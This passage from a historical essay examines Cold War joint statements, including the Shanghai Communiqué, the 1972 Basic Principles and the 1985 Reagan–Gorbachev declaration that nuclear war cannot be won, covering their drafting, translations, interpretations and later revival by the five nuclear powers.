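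On 14 November 1962, Defense Department staff who didn't know about the assurance completed a draft of *Some Lessons from Cuba*, a study of the crisis. *Some Lessons from Cuba* concluded that the Soviets had backed off once they were certain that the United States would use force. It treated a trade involving the Turkish bases as a proposal by the Soviets and the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann, not as one that Kennedy had accepted. But it warned that "more closely held material" might bear other lessons.

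Four of the twelve regular members of Kennedy's crisis committee never heard of the assurance, including Vice President Lyndon Johnson, who became president thirteen months later. Max Holland argues in the History News Network's *What Did LBJ Know About the Cuban Missile Crisis?* (2007) that Johnson came away from the crisis with a false belief in carefully measured force, which made him less willing to offer concessions over Vietnam. Holland concedes that knowing the truth might not have changed Johnson's decisions much, because Johnson also feared the political damage of losing a country to communism and the public would still have believed the legend.

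Leslie Gelb argued more broadly in *Foreign Policy* (2012) that believing Kennedy had won "without giving an inch" distorted American policy for fifty years. Sestanovich replied in *Of Myths and Missiles* (2012) that Kennedy had also made a public concession, the pledge not to invade Cuba, and that before Khrushchev heard about the Turkish offer, he had told his colleagues he would retreat. If so, the threat of force mattered more than Gelb allows, and the Pentagon staff were closer to the truth, though they did not know about the offer and could not check their view. When an understanding is kept private, later officials learn from a record that omits it, and that harm is easier to establish than any effect on Vietnam.

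### A joint text that records disagreement

Nixon visited China in February 1972, when the two governments had no diplomatic relations and were backing opposite sides in Vietnam. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, had brought a conventional draft communiqué to Beijing the previous October. Kissinger recalled in his memoirs that the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, dismissed it as the sort of document the Soviets would sign without meaning it. Zhou wanted the two sides to state their differences openly.

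Most of the *Joint Communique between the United States and China* (1972), usually called the Shanghai Communiqué, follows Zhou's plan. China declares, under the words "The Chinese side stated", that "the people want revolution" and that it supports the Vietnamese communists' seven-point peace proposal. The United States, under "The US side stated", praises individual freedom and cites a rival eight-point proposal. In a shorter joint passage, both governments commit to principles such as non-aggression and declare that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region.

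The separate statements resemble parallel readouts, but each government had seen the other's words and agreed to publish them beside its own. The communiqué therefore made the disagreements common knowledge, and neither side could later claim to be surprised by them. Publishing them also made the joint passage more believable, since two governments that had just contradicted each other about Vietnam and Korea were evidently not agreeing out of politeness.

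Taiwan was the hardest subject. The communist government in Beijing and the rival government in Taipei each claimed to be the rightful government of all China, including Taiwan. Beijing called Taiwan a province of China in its paragraph and demanded that American forces leave. In the American paragraph, Washington "acknowledges that all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait maintain" that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it, and "does not challenge that position".

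Strictly, the American sentence acknowledges what Chinese people believe about Taiwan without conceding that they are right. Washington avoided saying who owned Taiwan or which government was the rightful one, and it tied its promise of an eventual withdrawal to its hopes for a "peaceful settlement". Beijing gained a public assurance that the Americans wouldn't contest its central claim. Both negotiators could accept the wording because they knew it left the main question open.

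The trouble over "acknowledges" came later, from a change in the Chinese text. The 1972 Chinese version used *renshi dao*, roughly "is aware that". When Jimmy Carter's administration established diplomatic relations with Beijing, the *Joint Communique of the United States of America and the People's Republic of China* (1979) again used "acknowledges" in English, this time followed by "the Chinese position that there is but one China". But the Chinese version used *chengren*, which can also mean "recognise" and is the usual word for recognising a government.

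Michel Oksenberg (1979), the China specialist on Carter's National Security Council staff, explained in *A translation problem in the Joint Communique* that Carter's aides in Washington had worked entirely from the English and never saw the Chinese translation during the final talks in December 1978. State Department historians add that an American diplomat in Beijing, Stapleton Roy, noticed the word late on 15 December, just before the announcement. His office didn't alert Washington, partly because the Chinese said the change had no significance and several dictionaries supported them.

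Oksenberg feared that linguists would say the United States had accepted more than it meant to. He suggested replying that both sides had negotiated in English, that they had signed nothing, and that the British also translated *chengren* as "acknowledge". Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher later told the Senate that Washington regarded the English text as binding. This protects the American legal position but doesn't determine what Chinese readers understand. When a joint text is issued in two languages, each public may read a slightly different sentence, which officials on both sides can find convenient.

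### The Basic Principles and the 1973 agreement

Three months after leaving China, Nixon signed the kind of document that Zhou had mocked. He met Brezhnev in Moscow in May 1972, during détente, the period of reduced tension between their countries. They concluded two agreements limiting nuclear arms, and on 29 May they signed twelve Basic Principles of Relations. Kissinger had negotiated much of the text from a Soviet draft on a secret visit to Moscow the month before.

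In the first principle, the two governments declared that the nuclear age left no alternative to "peaceful coexistence". In the second, they promised restraint and recognised that "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage at the expense of the other, directly or indirectly" were inconsistent with their aims. They also agreed to respect each other's security interests on "the principle of equality".

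American officials put most weight on restraint and the clause about unilateral advantage. They hoped to discourage Moscow from exploiting wars and revolutions in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Soviet officials prized equality, which they took as American recognition of the Soviet Union as a superpower with an equal say in world affairs. In established Soviet doctrine, "peaceful coexistence" ruled out war between the two systems but allowed the struggle between them to continue, including Soviet help for what Moscow called national liberation movements. Brezhnev told a party congress in 1976 that détente did not abolish the laws of class struggle.

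The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Washington in June 1973, had a similar history. Brezhnev had first proposed that the two countries promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other. Kissinger thought this would undermine NATO, which relied on the threat of American nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. With help from a British diplomat, Thomas Brimelow, he turned the draft into a promise to avoid situations that might lead to nuclear war. The two countries also promised not to threaten or use force against each other, their allies or other countries where this might endanger peace. If a risk of nuclear conflict arose, they would hold "urgent consultations". Another article preserved each country's obligations to its allies.

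Moscow could present the agreement as a joint renunciation of nuclear war by the two leading powers, while Washington assured its allies that it had renounced no weapon. Chinese officials disliked the agreement and suspected the superpowers of settling world affairs between themselves, a practice that Nixon had joined China in condemning at Shanghai.

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel less than four months later. American critics complained that the Soviets had known of the attack in advance and not given proper warning. But during his June visit Brezhnev had pressed Nixon about the danger of war in the Middle East, and Soviet officials could argue that this was warning enough. On 24 October Brezhnev proposed sending Soviet and American troops to enforce a ceasefire, and said that he might act alone if Nixon refused. The Americans put their forces on alert before replying. They could accuse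 the Soviets of ignoring the agreement by threatening to act alone, and the Soviets could make the same accusation about the alert.

In 1975 Moscow armed one of the movements in Angola's civil war and helped Cuban troops fight there. Kissinger called this a breach of the 1972 principles. Soviet leaders saw no breach, since they had never agreed to abandon such movements. The two governments later quarrelled over Ethiopia, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended what remained of détente.

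### False agreement

The political scientist Alexander George argued in *Managing U.S.-Soviet Rivalry* (1983) that the Basic Principles had made matters worse. Nixon and Brezhnev appeared to have settled the rules of their competition, but they had only found phrases that hid their disagreement. Americans who believed in the rules then treated Soviet conduct in Africa as cheating. In a false agreement of this kind, the parties accept the same words but don't realise how differently they understand them.

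An example with invented figures shows how this breeds distrust. Suppose Washington is 90% confident that Moscow means to keep a promise of restraint and, if so, 90% confident that Moscow reads the promise as Washington does. Moscow then sends arms to Angola. A dishonest Soviet government would certainly have done this, but so would an honest one that read the promise differently. Washington had given the first possibility a 10% chance and the second a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1), so it should now put the chance that Moscow is dishonest at about 53% (0.10 / 0.19). If Washington had known all along that Moscow read the promise differently, its estimate would have stayed at 10% after the shipment.

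Others blame détente's failure on different causes. Kissinger maintained in his memoirs that the Watergate scandal and Congress had deprived him of the rewards and penalties he needed to influence Moscow. In 1974 Congress tied normal trade with the Soviet Union to freer emigration, mainly of Soviet Jews, and Moscow rejected the trade deal. A year later the Senate voted to stop covert American aid in Angola. Kissinger also denied that he had ever considered the principles a contract. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, pointed out in *Détente and Confrontation* (1985) that Washington sought unilateral advantages too, notably by shutting Moscow out of Middle East diplomacy, though he also thought the two sides' different ideas of détente mattered.

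These explanations probably account for more of the collapse than the wording does. The superpowers had clients and ambitions in the same regions, and would surely have clashed over Angola even if they had never signed any principles. George's argument is more convincing about the recriminations. Without the clause on unilateral advantage, Americans could still have objected to Soviet policy, but would have found it harder to call that policy a broken promise.

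Better drafting could not easily have solved the problem either. If Kissinger had insisted on a list of forbidden interventions, Brezhnev would have had to abandon his allies in Africa and Asia, and would presumably have asked Nixon to give up comparable American efforts. Neither leader was willing, so they could agree on a text only if it was ambiguous. The signing made the words common knowledge without establishing a common understanding of what they meant.

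Ambiguity worked better for Beijing and Washington over Taiwan than it did for Nixon and Brezhnev. The Shanghai Communiqué set out both governments' positions, so each knew where the other stood. They could leave Taiwan's status open because neither intended to settle it soon. Nixon and Brezhnev had agreed on vague rules of conduct, which their governments would have to apply as soon as the next crisis came.

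## The Geneva statement of 1985

Ronald Reagan used the 1985 sentence on his own for more than three years before he and Mikhail Gorbachev published it together. He seems to have said it first in a radio address on 17 April 1982, according to the historian Lawrence Wittner in Boston Review. Reagan added that he could only say "I'm with you" to people who protested against nuclear war.

The protesters were probably Reagan's main audience. A campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals had broad support in the United States, and huge crowds in Western Europe were marching against the American missiles due there in late 1983. The White House sent officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies around the country to argue against the freeze. In November 1982 Reagan charged that "Soviet agents" had started the freeze movement.

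Reagan probably believed the sentence all the same. Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, describe his 1979 visit to the underground centre in Colorado that tracks incoming missiles. He was appalled to learn there that the United States could not stop even one. Many of his advisers thought he could never have ordered a nuclear strike.

But Moscow had reasons for doubt. Reagan was expanding his nuclear forces, and he recalled in his memoirs that some people in the Pentagon "thought in terms of fighting and winning a nuclear war". Americans had similar doubts about the Soviet Union. Richard Pipes, a historian who advised Reagan early in his presidency, had argued in 1977 that the Soviets thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, although Leonid Brezhnev said in 1981 that it was madness to count on winning one.

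Repeating the sentence did not remove these doubts. Reagan used almost the same words in the Japanese parliament on 11 November 1983, the same week that the NATO exercise Able Archer led the KGB to warn the Kremlin of a possible surprise attack. In his State of the Union address on 25 January 1984, he spoke directly to the Soviet people and called the sentence the only "sane policy" for both countries. He added that the only value in having nuclear weapons was to make sure nobody ever used them.

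### A Soviet proposal in American words

In March 1985, the month he became Soviet leader, Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that trust would suffer if a government talked "as if in two languages", one in private and another for the audience. On 12 September he suggested that the two leaders reach an understanding on the "inadmissibility" of nuclear war. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, met George Shultz, the American secretary of state, in New York on 25 October and proposed that the leaders make a joint statement on the subject in Geneva.

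The Soviets had proposed a joint statement about nuclear war, and Reagan replied with his own wording in his *Letter From President Reagan to Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev* of 31 October. Rather than adopt the word "inadmissibility", he wrote that, as he had repeatedly made clear, a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He told Gorbachev that Shultz would discuss the matter in Moscow.

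Reagan also warned Gorbachev that "overly vague or rhetorical language" had raised expectations the two countries couldn't sustain. He presumably meant the texts Nixon and Brezhnev signed in 1972 and 1973.

The two governments arrived in Geneva without an agreed draft, although they had exchanged ideas for one. Shultz had handed Shevardnadze an American draft communiqué in New York, and the Soviets had promised to send wording on nuclear war the next day. State Department historians have found neither text.

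The Los Angeles Times' *Shultz, Soviets Set Pre-Summit Talks* reported that both sides still hoped at that point to negotiate most issues before the summit. Washington then failed to produce a text. Hunt and Reynolds blame infighting over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles, and say the failure made Moscow doubt whether the Americans were serious.

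Reagan gave Gorbachev a more personal explanation, according to American minutes published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation as *Cold War* (1985). He had worried about how people would see a prearranged communiqué, and at an economic summit early in his presidency he had disliked hearing one leader read out a "pre-cooked document" on behalf of the others.

### What the leaders said in private

Reagan and Gorbachev first met on the morning of 19 November, with only their interpreters present. Reagan said that they were the only two people who could start a third world war and also the only two who could bring peace. According to the American minutes in the Reagan Library's *Geneva Summit Records*, Gorbachev observed that the American side "says that nuclear war cannot be permitted". He argued that they needed to find a formula at Geneva that would move the talks forward, and to tell the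 world something about ending the arms race.

Gorbachev thus knew what Reagan professed to believe before drafting began in Geneva. The leaders then argued at length about SDI, and at one point Gorbachev asked, "Do you take us for idiots?" He feared that SDI would let the Americans strike first and then shield themselves from retaliation.

By the afternoon of 20 November, Reagan and Gorbachev still hadn't decided whether to publish anything together. Shultz said they could issue a compilation of everything they had agreed on, make separate statements at the same place with some parallel wording, release a short joint report that they had met and would meet again, or speak at different sites. Gorbachev said he didn't insist on a joint text, but he thought a mere list of minor agreements would be inappropriate.

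After dinner that evening, Shultz suggested that both leaders also speak at the closing ceremony. Gorbachev was reluctant because he feared that an unfortunate phrase in a speech might detract from the joint text. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *After dinner conversation between President Reagan and Mr. Gorbachev* (1985), he argued that the text would show their peoples and the world that the leaders had reached common judgements despite deep differences. It would also give each of them a basis for later statements to allies and legislatures. Reagan replied that people had placed great hope in the summit and needed to hear from the leaders themselves that the meetings would continue. They agreed to speak for two or three minutes each.

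Gorbachev's remarks are the clearest evidence of what either leader expected from publishing the statement, and they are almost entirely about people who were not at the meeting. He didn't suggest that he needed a text to learn what Reagan thought or to be sure that Reagan had understood him.

When Reagan said the line alone, a Soviet official could dismiss it as an appeal to American voters, and an American could doubt that Moscow agreed. Once Gorbachev had approved the same words, each government could quote them to the other without relying on either side's propaganda. Reagan also lost some control over the line, since he could no longer drop it without Moscow noticing.

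### A night of drafting

American and Soviet officials had been trying to agree on joint language since 11:30 a.m. on 20 November. Their hardest subject was arms reductions. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, asked the Soviets to accept cuts of 50% "to equal ceilings on specific, comparable categories" of weapons. The Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov replied that 50% meant nothing until they had agreed what it applied to. In the final text the leaders endorsed "the principle of 50% reductions", with the words "appropriately applied" included because the two sides still disagreed about what the 50% applied to.

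Several working drafts survive in the files of Robert Linhard, an arms control specialist on Reagan's National Security Council staff. In one typed version, the two countries agree to "base their relations on the premise that nuclear war is inadmissible" and declare that such a war would have no winner and must never be "unleashed". The draft has no author's name but is very probably Soviet, because it uses Gorbachev's word "inadmissible" and its paragraph on arms talks matches one elsewhere in the folder with the handwritten label "Soviet proposal".

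On one copy, someone seems to have crossed out the passage about inadmissibility and written in Reagan's wording, replacing "unleashed" with "fought". The handwriting is hard to read, but the change fits both the letters of the previous two months and Hunt and Reynolds's description of the sentence as Reagan's formulation, which Gorbachev embraced.

The Americans objected to the Soviet wording, though nobody seems to have disputed that a nuclear war was unwinnable. A promise to "base their relations" on a premise would have brought the two countries closer to the general principles of 1972 that Reagan distrusted. The probable Soviet draft also contained a promise not to infringe on each other's "legitimate security interests in some other way", which Gorbachev could have quoted against SDI. The negotiators removed both phrases.

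The word "unleashed" had another disadvantage for Washington, because a country unleashes a nuclear war by using nuclear weapons first. The Soviet Union had publicly promised not to do that, while NATO reserved the right to do so if it was losing a conventional war. A declaration that nuclear war must never be unleashed would therefore have sounded like a criticism of NATO's strategy. "Fought" has a wider meaning and doesn't imply criticism of either side.

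At about 10:30 p.m., the leaders told their aides to work all night if necessary. Shultz had just heard that the Soviets were going back on settled points and trying to link a cultural agreement to one on civil aviation. Rozanne Ridgway, an assistant secretary of state, and Aleksandr Bessmertnykh of the Soviet Foreign Ministry negotiated until about 6 a.m., according to Shultz's memoirs, which the U.S. State Department cites. The department's historians have found no formal record of those talks, so it is uncertain which side conceded which wording.

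### The sentence and the two beside it

The 1985 sentence makes a factual claim, that nobody can win a nuclear war, and sets a rule against fighting one. The rule doesn't follow strictly from the claim, since a country under attack may fight a war it can't win. The leaders didn't explain what the rule required of them, and they made no promise about which weapons to build, how to target them or when to use them.

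In the next sentence, Reagan and Gorbachev "emphasized the importance of preventing any war between them, whether nuclear or conventional". This clause mattered most in Europe, where NATO feared the larger conventional forces of the Soviet Union and its allies. If the leaders had condemned only nuclear war, they might have seemed to treat an invasion with tanks as less serious. Yet stressing the importance of preventing a war is a weaker commitment than declaring that it must never happen. The words "between them" also left out the wars each side was fighting or supporting elsewhere, such as the Soviet war in Afghanistan.

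The third sentence of the passage reads, "They will not seek to achieve military superiority." This pledge was arguably a bigger concession for Reagan than the sentence about nuclear war, because the 1980 Republican platform on which he won the presidency had promised to reach "military superiority". The probable Soviet draft began the pledge with "Accordingly", presenting it as a consequence of the horror of nuclear war. The final text omits that word and states the pledge independently.

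The leaders didn't define superiority, and each could believe that only the other was seeking it. In a letter to Gorbachev that December, Reagan wrote that he had been struck by Gorbachev's conviction that SDI was meant to secure a strategic advantage. Reagan thought a shield could threaten nobody and offered to share it, but Gorbachev didn't believe the offer. The National Security Archive's *To the Geneva Summit* (2005) reports that Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on the Soviet Union, later said Gorbachev had made a "strategic error" by not pressing for a written commitment to share. Such a promise would have shown whether Reagan meant the superiority pledge to cover missile defence.

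### Two English versions and a Russian one

The Americans and the Soviets published slightly different English texts of the statement. The American version is at the Reagan Library (1985), and a Canadian communist newspaper printed a lightly edited Soviet version under the headline *Geneva Summit* (1985).

| Subject | American version | Soviet version in English |
|---|---|---|
| The two sides on nuclear war | "have agreed that" | "are stating that" |
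| Missiles to limit | "an interim INF agreement" | "an interim agreement on medium-range missiles in Europe" |
| Individuals, such as people refused permission to emigrate | "humanitarian cases" | "matters concerning individual citizens" |

The first difference is small but may have been deliberate. On one of Linhard's drafts, someone seems to have struck out "have agreed" and written "state" above it, so the negotiators had probably discussed the verb. Governments that "have agreed" on something have accepted it between themselves, while governments that "state" it are addressing the world. But both versions made it equally clear that each leader had approved the sentence.

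The other differences had more practical importance. Washington wanted an agreement on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) to cover Soviet missiles in Asia as well as in Europe, but a reader of the Soviet version would have thought that only Europe was at issue. "Humanitarian cases" suggests that the Soviet state was mistreating people, while "matters concerning individual citizens" could describe routine administrative delays.

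The Russian version of the sentence about nuclear war kept the verb *razvyazat'*, "to unleash", which the Americans had apparently removed from the English. The Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, used the same wording in its resolution on the summit. It praised the leaders' understanding that nobody could win a nuclear war and that it "must never be unleashed", according to a translation held by DTIC, the Pentagon's technical library. As with the two versions of the 1979 communiqué between Washington and Beijing, each public read a sentence that suited its own government. But the difference did far less harm than the quarrels over the 1972 principles, since both versions clearly rejected nuclear war and neither government had to apply the sentence to a particular case.

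### How each leader used it at home

Gorbachev had gone to Geneva hoping to stop SDI and get Reagan to reaffirm SALT II, an unratified 1979 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. He achieved neither. Back in Moscow, he repeatedly stressed the sentence about nuclear war and played down the quarrel over weapons in space, according to the National Security Archive.

Gorbachev was more guarded with Communist Party officials. At a party conference on 28 November, he said that Reagan was "maneuvering" and that the main American positions hadn't changed, and he called the defence industry "sacred". Soviet officials could thus hear from Gorbachev himself that the Geneva sentence wasn't an instruction to relax.

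Anatoly Chernyaev, a party official who had helped draft Soviet positions for the summit, was more hopeful. He wrote in his diary on 24 November that the military balance had not changed but the summit was a turning point, because the leaders had come to understand that nobody would start a nuclear war. Chernyaev had not been in Geneva and was relying on a senior colleague's account.

Reagan presented the summit to Americans as a victory. He had refused to give up SDI and had pressed Gorbachev on human rights. His officials found other parts of the joint statement more useful than the sentence on nuclear war. Soon after the summit, they replied to a letter about Soviet human rights by pointing out that Moscow had agreed on the importance of resolving humanitarian cases (Reagan Library, 1985).

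Outsiders began quoting the statement at once. William Kashtan, the leader of the Communist Party of Canada, said that Washington "was compelled to say" that a nuclear war cannot be won. He was wrong, since the words were Reagan's. Kashtan then cited the pledge not to seek military superiority and accused the American arms industry and its allies in the government of still seeking it. He could hold Washington to the joint text, but the text gave him no way to prove a breach.

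### From Reykjavik to the INF Treaty

In January 1986 Gorbachev published a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. That May, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the SALT II limits. Both positions were consistent with the Geneva statement, which set no limits of its own.

Reagan and Gorbachev met again at Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev offered to halve long-range arsenals and remove all American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe if Reagan would confine work on SDI to laboratories for ten years. Gorbachev's briefing papers warned that, without this limit, the cuts would help the United States achieve "a decisive military advantage". Eleven months after Reagan had promised not to seek superiority, Soviet officials evidently still thought he might gain it. Reagan refused to restrict SDI and the talks failed, although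 the leaders had come close to agreement on intermediate-range missiles.

The deadlock ended in February 1987, when Gorbachev stopped insisting that a treaty on those missiles depend on SDI. He and Reagan signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December. It abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, wherever they were, and let each side inspect the other's bases. In the preamble, the two countries warned that nuclear war would have "devastating consequences for all mankind", but didn't repeat the 1985 sentence.

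The leaders restated the sentence two days later in the joint statement that closed the Washington summit. As in Geneva, officials were still negotiating when the leaders met on the last day, this time over arms control passages, according to the U.S. State Department. Reagan and Gorbachev called the sentence their "solemn conviction" and said they were determined to prevent any war between their countries. They also renewed their pledge not to seek military superiority.

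Reagan and Gorbachev reaffirmed all three points in Moscow in mid-1988, according to an abridged text at Alpha History. The clause on preventing war was stronger than in 1985, expressing a "determination" to prevent war where the earlier text had emphasised the importance of preventing it. The clause on superiority was perhaps slightly weaker, because it now concerned intentions, which can change. In 1985 the leaders had promised not to seek superiority, while in 1988 they recorded "their disavowal of any intention" to achieve it.

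### Did the sentence help bring the treaty about?

The Gorbachev Foundation calls the Geneva statement an important milestone on the way to ending the Cold War. The summit plainly was one, but it is much harder to show that the sentence itself had any effect. If it reassured Moscow that Washington didn't hope to win a nuclear war, Soviet leaders might have felt able to give up more weapons. The Reykjavik briefing papers suggest it reassured them only a little.

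Historians have offered several other explanations for the improvement in relations, including that the 1983 war scare changed Reagan. Hunt and Reynolds write that the Soviet reaction to Able Archer shocked him and prompted a conciliatory speech in January 1984. The scare may have made him keener on talks, but he had first used the sentence nineteen months before the exercise, so the scare can't explain it.

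Wittner credits the anti-nuclear movement for the same speech, and for much else. Protests had frightened allied governments, and Congress funded only 50 of the 200 MX missiles that Reagan wanted. Wittner also quotes Gorbachev telling the Politburo in February 1987 that separating the INF talks from SDI "will be our response to the state of public opinion around the world". This quotation is direct evidence about the decision that made the treaty possible, but Gorbachev may have had other reasons that he didn't need to explain to his colleagues.

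The strain on the Soviet economy was surely one reason Gorbachev wanted a deal. Hunt and Reynolds estimate that 20 or 30% of Soviet output went to the military. Shortly before Reykjavik, Gorbachev warned his advisers that without compromise the country would be drawn into an arms race it would lose. Economic strain explains the timing less well, since the economy had also been weak under leaders who made no such offers.

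Personal trust probably helped too. Gorbachev later spoke of a "spark of electric mutual trust" in Geneva, and Shultz wrote in a passage quoted by the Nuclear Museum that "the personal chemistry was apparent" at the final ceremony. That trust had limits, and Reagan stopped writing to Gorbachev by hand after Gorbachev announced his abolition plan with only a day's warning. Still, the two men kept meeting after failures that might have ended talks between other leaders. An essay in War on the Rocks credits the bureaucratic skill of Paul Nitze, Reagan's veteran arms control adviser, as well as the ambitions of the two leaders.

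These causes could all have operated at once, and together they leave little to attribute to the sentence. Reagan had proposed abolishing intermediate-range missiles in 1981, and the main obstacle in 1986 was SDI, on which the joint statement had settled nothing. The sentence may have helped most by giving Gorbachev something to show for a summit where he had failed to get what he wanted, so that he could defend further meetings to his colleagues. But he and Reagan had agreed on the first day to exchange visits, before their aides drafted the statement, so he might well have kept meeting Reagan without it.

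### Does the sentence weaken deterrence?

In the 1980s NATO threatened to use nuclear weapons if it couldn't stop a Soviet invasion by other means. A threat works only if the enemy thinks it might be carried out. The objection to an American president declaring that a nuclear war "must never be fought" is that Moscow may conclude he would rather accept defeat in Europe than fight one, and allies may stop relying on his protection. Reagan was especially open to this criticism because some of his own advisers doubted that he would ever order a nuclear strike.

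Defenders of the sentence can reply that deterrence exists to prevent a nuclear war, so a government can condemn such a war and still threaten retaliation. Reagan had combined the two ideas in his 1984 State of the Union address. The clause on conventional war also supports this reply, because in it the leaders declared that they wanted to prevent the invasion that might lead to nuclear use.

Deterrence can also survive considerable doubt. Suppose that an attacker would gain 1 by conquering West Germany and lose 100 if NATO responded with nuclear weapons. If the attacker thinks the probability of that response is p, attacking is worth (1 − p) − 100p on average, or 1 − 101p, which is negative whenever p is above about 1%. Even if the Geneva sentence had cut Moscow's estimate from 20% to 10%, an invasion would still have had an expected loss of about 9. These figures are invented. The objection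 has more force for minor provocations, where the chance of a nuclear response may already be close to zero.

Critics also can't easily claim both that the sentence was empty talk and that it undermined NATO. If it didn't reassure Moscow, it presumably didn't signal weakness to Moscow either. Allies might have taken it more seriously than the Soviets did, but American policy gave them little reason to. According to Hunt and Reynolds, National Security Council staff suggested early in 1986 that the United States renounce the first use of nuclear weapons. The staff would hardly have needed to suggest this if they thought Reagan had already done it in Geneva. The United States kept the option of first use.

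The British and West German governments were hostile to the INF Treaty, which removed missiles from Europe. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, recalled that she had always disliked the proposal to abolish the missiles and had gone along with it "in the hope that the Soviets would never accept".

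## How five nuclear powers came to repeat the sentence

After Reagan and Gorbachev renewed the 1985 sentence in Moscow in 1988, American and Russian leaders stopped repeating it together. John Gittings wrote in *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States* (2022) that the formula "lay dormant for decades". Nobody seems to have decided to drop it. The Cold War ended soon afterwards, and leaders who were dismantling thousands of warheads had little need to deny that they hoped to win a nuclear war. PIR Center's *Nuclear war to prevent, arms race to avoid* (2022) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, later said the end of the Cold War had left people with the "dangerous falsehood" that the threat of nuclear war was over.

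### Moscow and Beijing ask for it back

On 18 October 2018, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told French journalists that it "might be a good idea" for Moscow and Washington to reaffirm that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to the Russian news agency TASS. He also complained that a new American doctrine lowered the threshold for using nuclear weapons.

That month Russia also sent Washington a draft joint declaration, ahead of a visit by John Bolton, Donald Trump's national security adviser. The draft used "unleashed" where Reagan had said "fought", as the Russian version had in 1985. Six months later the newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had never answered, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Ignored Russia's Nuclear War Prevention Pact* (2019). An American embassy spokeswoman told Kommersant that Washington pursued arms control with partners "that honor their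 commitments responsibly". The United States was then leaving the INF Treaty, which it accused Russia of violating.

China asked for the sentence a little later. In May 2019, the *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Third Session of the Preparatory Committee* (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2019) urged all five nuclear-weapon states to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but didn't mention the sentence. By November, Fu Cong, the ministry's head of arms control, wanted all five to reaffirm the sentence, which he called a "famous motto". In *The Future of Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Regime*, Fu (2019) also demanded that Washington stop building its missile defences.

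Both governments had attached the sentence to complaints about American weapons, so an American who repeated it might have seemed to accept the complaints. Thomas Countryman, a former head of arms control at the State Department, wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2020) that no American official was allowed to repeat it. The White House reportedly feared sending the wrong message to North Korea. Michael Krepon, a veteran arms control analyst, wrote in *The Canonical Affirmation* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) that he thought the administration was worried about weakening deterrence.

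Christopher Ford led the American delegation when the five powers met in London in February 2020. He later made the familiar objection that taking "must never be fought" literally would undermine deterrence. In *Nuclear Doctrines and Prospects for P5 Dialogue* (2025), Ford says he would have explained the sentence as an earnest hope that doesn't reduce anyone's determination to deter aggression. The five foreign ministers left the sentence out of their joint statement in March 2020 for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's fiftieth anniversary.

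### The campaigners

Former officials from several countries were meanwhile pressing for the sentence to be repeated. Sam Nunn, a former American senator, and Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, led the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group in Washington. In October 2018 Nunn urged Trump and Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, to open talks on strategic stability by repeating the sentence, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018). Moniz told Lavrov at a meeting a year later that such a statement would be vital, TASS reported.

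Nunn and Moniz also helped convene the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group with Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, Wolfgang Ischinger, a German diplomat, and Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister. In August 2020, 47 people from 16 countries signed the group's appeal to leaders to reinforce the principle, according to the Russian International Affairs Council's *Reinforcing the Principle that a Nuclear War Cannot be Won*. Having conveners from both Russia and NATO countries made the group harder for either side to dismiss as the other's lobby.

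### What a refusal conveys

Others can infer something from a government's failure to repeat an old sentence only after someone, such as a rival, has proposed that it do so. The Russian analyst Andrey Baklitskiy made this point about the five powers in a remark quoted by PIR Center. He thought that saying nuclear war is bad was a banality for them, but that "when they can't even say it", people should start worrying.

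An invented example shows why refusing to sign the sentence can reveal more than signing it. Suppose an observer believes there is a 10% chance that a government thinks it could win a nuclear war. A government that thinks so refuses to sign 60% of the time. One that doesn't still refuses 30% of the time, perhaps because it worries about deterrence or distrusts whoever proposed the words. A refusal raises the observer's estimate from 10% to about 18% (0.06 / 0.33), while a signature lowers it only to about 6% (0.04 / 0.67).

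Now suppose that other powers have signed and the pressure to sign has grown, so that the two kinds of government refuse only 30% and 5% of the time. A refusal raises the estimate to 40% (0.03 / 0.075), and a signature lowers it only to about 8%. If pressure mostly moves governments that had innocent reasons for refusing, each new signatory makes refusing more damaging and signing less impressive.

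A government can also propose a sentence because it expects a refusal. When Kommersant published its story, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, complained that Washington had not answered Russia's initiatives. Russia gained some credit for peaceful intentions without doing anything. The offer may still have been sincere, but Washington had reason to suspect a trap, and other governments had reason not to read too much into Washington's silence.

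### Biden, Putin and Xi

Joe Biden succeeded Trump in January 2021 and quickly extended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. On 16 June he met Putin in Geneva, and they reaffirmed the 1985 sentence in a Joint Statement on Strategic Stability. On 28 June Putin and Xi Jinping made a similar declaration in a text marking twenty years of their countries' friendship treaty. The English version states that nuclear war "has no winners and should never be unleashed". Gittings noticed that the Chinese Foreign Ministry left this passage out of its summary, which is odd because Fu had been asking for the sentence since 2019.

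Washington and Moscow had now published the sentence together, and so had Moscow and Beijing, but Biden and Xi had not. Some analysts thought a declaration including both men would be worth more than the two separate ones, according to the European Leadership Network's *What is the Reagan-Gorbachev Formula?*. The network, a group of mostly former European officials, joined three other groups that June in calling on all five powers to make the statement together. Sergei Ryabkov, Lavrov's deputy, said he hoped they would.

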